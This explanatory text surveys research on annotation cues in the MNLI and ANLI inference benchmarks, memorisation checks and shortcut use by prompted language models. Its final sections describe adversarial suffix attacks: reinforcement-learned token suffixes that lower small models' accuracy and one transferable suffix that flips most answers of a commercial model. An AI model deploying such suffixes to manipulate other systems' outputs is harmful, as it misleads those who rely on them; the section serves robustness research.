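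### MNLI against ANLI

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is an inference dataset designed to avoid such cues. Given a premise and a label, annotators wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but might fool a model. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled it. The first of three rounds used BERT-large, and the later two used RoBERTa models trained on the examples collected so far. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) argues that annotators can exploit a model's bias and so produce training examples that counteract it. For example, if a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, annotators can write entailments with "not". The method reduced the cues but did not remove them. A simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores 42% to 43% on ANLI, compared with 54.3% on MNLI.

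Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight prompted language models on both datasets. On damaged text, these models often default to one answer. When nouns were removed from MNLI, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer for 96% of items. Raw accuracy then understates how well a model can tell the items apart, so the researchers subtracted each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring answer. This correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $R$ on MNLI without nouns from 22 to 49. Qwen's 68% is also a corrected figure, up from a raw accuracy of about 63%.

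The table shows accuracy on intact items and $R$ without nouns. ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds. The fine-tuned encoder is RoBERTa-base for MNLI and RoBERTa-large for ANLI. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 provide no answer scores, so their figures are uncorrected.

| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
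| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The systems that answer directly retain 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, since the two OLMo models retain almost the same share on MNLI. The encoder and the prompted models both show the contrast between datasets, which suggests that it comes more from the datasets than from the models' training.

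Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retains nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This might mean that reasoning changes how a model uses the remaining words. But this is only one model, tested on 400 items per task, and its figures lack the correction that greatly changed DeepSeek's.

### Memorisation

MNLI has been online since 2017, so a language model may have been trained on its test items and may recognise them even with the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

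They first hid one word in each item and had Qwen predict it. When the word did not occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen predicted it correctly in 29% of MNLI items and in 27% to 34% of ANLI items, depending on the round. They then measured the probabilities that models assigned to the rarest words in each item, which should be higher if a model has seen the text before. OLMo 3 32B assigned the highest probabilities to items from ANLI's first two rounds, not to those from MNLI.

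The third check was more direct, because OLMo's developers publish their pre-training data. The researchers searched an earlier version of these data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. ANLI's early premises come from Wikipedia, which explains the difference. Finding long hypotheses would be better evidence that a model had seen the benchmark itself, but the search found at most 4% of those from either dataset.

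If exposure helped, damage should affect items with a known premise less than the rest. Across four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage, 7 of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, when chance alone would produce about four. The differences went in both directions and averaged less than one point. However, the search could not detect paraphrased or reformatted copies, and the developers of the other models have not published comparable data.

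### Shortcuts on MNLI itself

The researchers then used a hypothesis-only classifier to split MNLI into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If a model uses the same cues as the classifier, damage that leaves those cues intact should reduce its performance less on easy items than on hard ones.

Qwen and both OLMo models lost less on easy items than on hard ones when nouns or the premise were removed. For OLMo 3 32B, the difference was 7.5 points without nouns and 18.1 points without the premise. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not", "no" and "never", and under that deletion the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones.

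Adverbs, which include "not" and "never", seem especially useful on MNLI. When the researchers kept adverbs as well as nouns and verbs, the four open models retained 19 to 24 percentage points more of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 1 to 5 points more on ANLI. Keeping adjectives instead of adverbs helped on both datasets.

The hosted models, which the researchers could query but not run themselves, did not follow this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when nouns were missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less on easy items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. These models may use cues that a word-counting classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap. They may also have memorised MNLI, but nobody outside the companies knows whether their training data include it.

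### New items that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. Most premises came from Wikipedia articles created after 1 September 2026, and two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses. For 168 of the final items, the researchers gave these models MNLI's instructions and examples from its training data. For another 148, they told the models to avoid the best-known cues, including negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled every candidate item, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

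The MNLI-style items have stronger cues than MNLI. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items without seeing a premise, compared with 54.3% on MNLI and 41.9% on the cue-free items. This fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models exaggerate the crowdworkers' habits.

The table shows $R$ on the new items. The ANLI column repeats the figures without nouns from above.

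| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | No nouns: ANLI | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 29 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 19 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 26 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 25 | 46 | 70 |
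| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 23 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | 38 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns are removed, all eight models retain more of their performance on MNLI-style items than on cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs remain, the seven models tested retain more on the cue-free items. The advantage of easy items over hard ones also reappears within the MNLI-style set, this time with the hosted models included. Without nouns, the models lose 11 to 28 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones, and the difference is reliable for seven of the eight.

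Memorisation cannot explain these results, but they do not prove that the models use a shortcut. Suppose the premise is "The bridge opened in October" and the hypothesis is "The bridge did not open in October". Deleting "not" makes the premise appear to entail the hypothesis, so a model that compares the sentences properly will get the item wrong. In a contradiction without negation, the conflict lies in the nouns and verbs, so the same model will lose more accuracy when nouns are deleted. The reversal shows which words carry the information about the label, but it could come from a model that reads these words correctly or from one that merely associates "not" with contradiction.

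Known cues also explain only part of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. The hypothesis-only classifier does about equally badly on ANLI and on the cue-free items, yet OLMo 3 32B retains 57% on the cue-free items and 19% on ANLI. In five of the seven models that answer directly, the gap between the cue-free items and ANLI is larger than the gap between the two styles of new items. ANLI probably depends more on specific facts, since removing numerals leaves the four open models with 96% to 98% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI.

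Most of the new items were labelled by only one volunteer each, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer than the MNLI-style ones. But the difference between the two styles is in the same direction for every model, which would be unlikely if label noise had caused it.

### Able to use a cue, or dependent on it

Removing nouns forces a model to answer from the remaining words, so a model that then relies on "not" may ignore it as a cue when it can read the whole pair. On intact cue-free items, the eight models score 93% to 98%, so they can draw inferences without the best-known cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a high MNLI score neither confirms nor refutes understanding, because a model could reach it either by drawing inferences or by using cues.

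They also found that accuracy on damaged text can come from prior knowledge. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence for the answers. A classifier that saw only the yes/no questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Yet five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. These figures use AUC, which does not change if a model favours one answer. The models had probably learned many of the answers in training.

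This may also explain why removing the premise does not produce the usual contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Six language models retained 17% to 39% on MNLI and 15% to 37% on ANLI, and three retained more on ANLI. Many of ANLI's hypotheses are about people and events from Wikipedia, so a model can sometimes judge them without the premise.

### Cues from the prompt and from further training

A prompted model can also pick up a cue from examples in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang and colleagues (2023) planted cues in such examples and found that models used them to label new inputs, even when a cue appeared only once. Cues near the end of the prompt had more influence. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) review the growing research on this problem in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. Prompting a model with SNLI examples could therefore pass on some of SNLI's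 artefacts without fine-tuning, although planted cues are much more regular than natural ones.

A few examples in a prompt do not have all the effects of training. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI without nouns rises from 72.8% to 77.7% when it is also trained without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that OLMo 3 32B retained 72% on MNLI whether the five examples in its prompt lacked nouns or were intact.

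*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models are influenced by how common the words in a sentence pair are even before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on inference datasets strengthens this bias. The fine-tuned models did poorly on items where word frequency pointed to the wrong answer. Frequency is partly real evidence, since an entailment often replaces a specific word with a more general one, and general words tend to be more common. The weakness seems to come from both pre-training and the benchmark.

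### Fixed suffixes on prompted models

A model can use a cue without being vulnerable to it as a trigger. Suppose that comparing the premise with the hypothesis in an intact pair adds 4 to the log-odds of entailment over contradiction, and that "never" subtracts 1.5. The total is 2.5, so the model still answers "entailment" with a probability of 92%. If the nouns are removed and the comparison adds only 0.5, the total is −1 and the model answers "contradiction". The word determines the answer for the damaged pair, but an attacker could not change the answer for the intact pair by adding it. A trigger also need not be a label cue, as shown by the four-character strings that made a sentiment model misclassify text.

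Vulnerability to attacks therefore has to be tested separately. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) tested three small prompted models on SST-2, RTE and three other tasks. It inserted a suffix of 4, 6 or 10 tokens between the item and the words "The answer is:", and used reinforcement learning to find suffixes that lowered the probability of the correct answer. The results are clearest for Qwen2-1.5B, because TinyLlama scored only 50% on SST-2 without an attack, and both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 scored close to chance on RTE.

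| Suffix on Qwen2-1.5B | SST-2 (89% without it) | RTE (83% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| four tokens, method of Wallace and colleagues | −7 points | −15 points |
| four tokens, reinforcement learning | −14 points | −22 points |
| ten tokens, reinforcement learning | −21 points | −24 points |

A suffix that forced one answer on every SST-2 item would lower the score by about 39 points, and even the ten-token suffix lowered it by only about half that much. On fine-tuned SST-2 models, the best triggers came close to forcing one label. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the suffix search covered several tasks at once and the suffix was next to the answer instead of in front of the review.

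The results on RTE show the opposite. The best triggers against fine-tuned RTE models changed at most 18% of predictions. Qwen2's loss of 24 points means that the suffix changed at least 24% of its predictions, even though it was not fine-tuned on RTE for the experiment. Artefacts in RTE's small training set are therefore unlikely to explain the loss, unless Qwen2's developers had included RTE in its earlier training.

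The experiment did not include random suffixes for comparison, which matters because small models are sensitive to harmless changes in the prompt. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, tested the same three models with and without four examples in the prompt. Without any attack, adding the examples lowered Qwen2's accuracy on SST-2 from 91% to 76% and raised TinyLlama's from 45% to 86%. Qwen2's 15-point drop is as large as the effect of the four-token suffix. Soor and colleagues also searched for suffixes that did not contain the answer words, and report that suffixes found on one model lowered the accuracy of others.

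Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, found a larger effect across tasks in Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text by returning a probability for each option. For each dataset, they searched for one suffix that would change Jev's answers, mostly to questions about a text's topic. The suffixes changed 43% of correct, confident answers on new documents, while a neutral note changed none. One suffix, found with a question about computer science papers, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, including one where the question is whether a news story is about sport.

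A word that happens to predict a label in one dataset should not work for unrelated questions, so this suffix must exploit something more general in how Jev processes text, like the triggers that Xu, Chen and colleagues found without any task data. For SNLI and MNLI, a more informative test would put "nobody", "never" and equally common neutral words in front of intact hypotheses and compare how often each word makes current prompted models change their answers.
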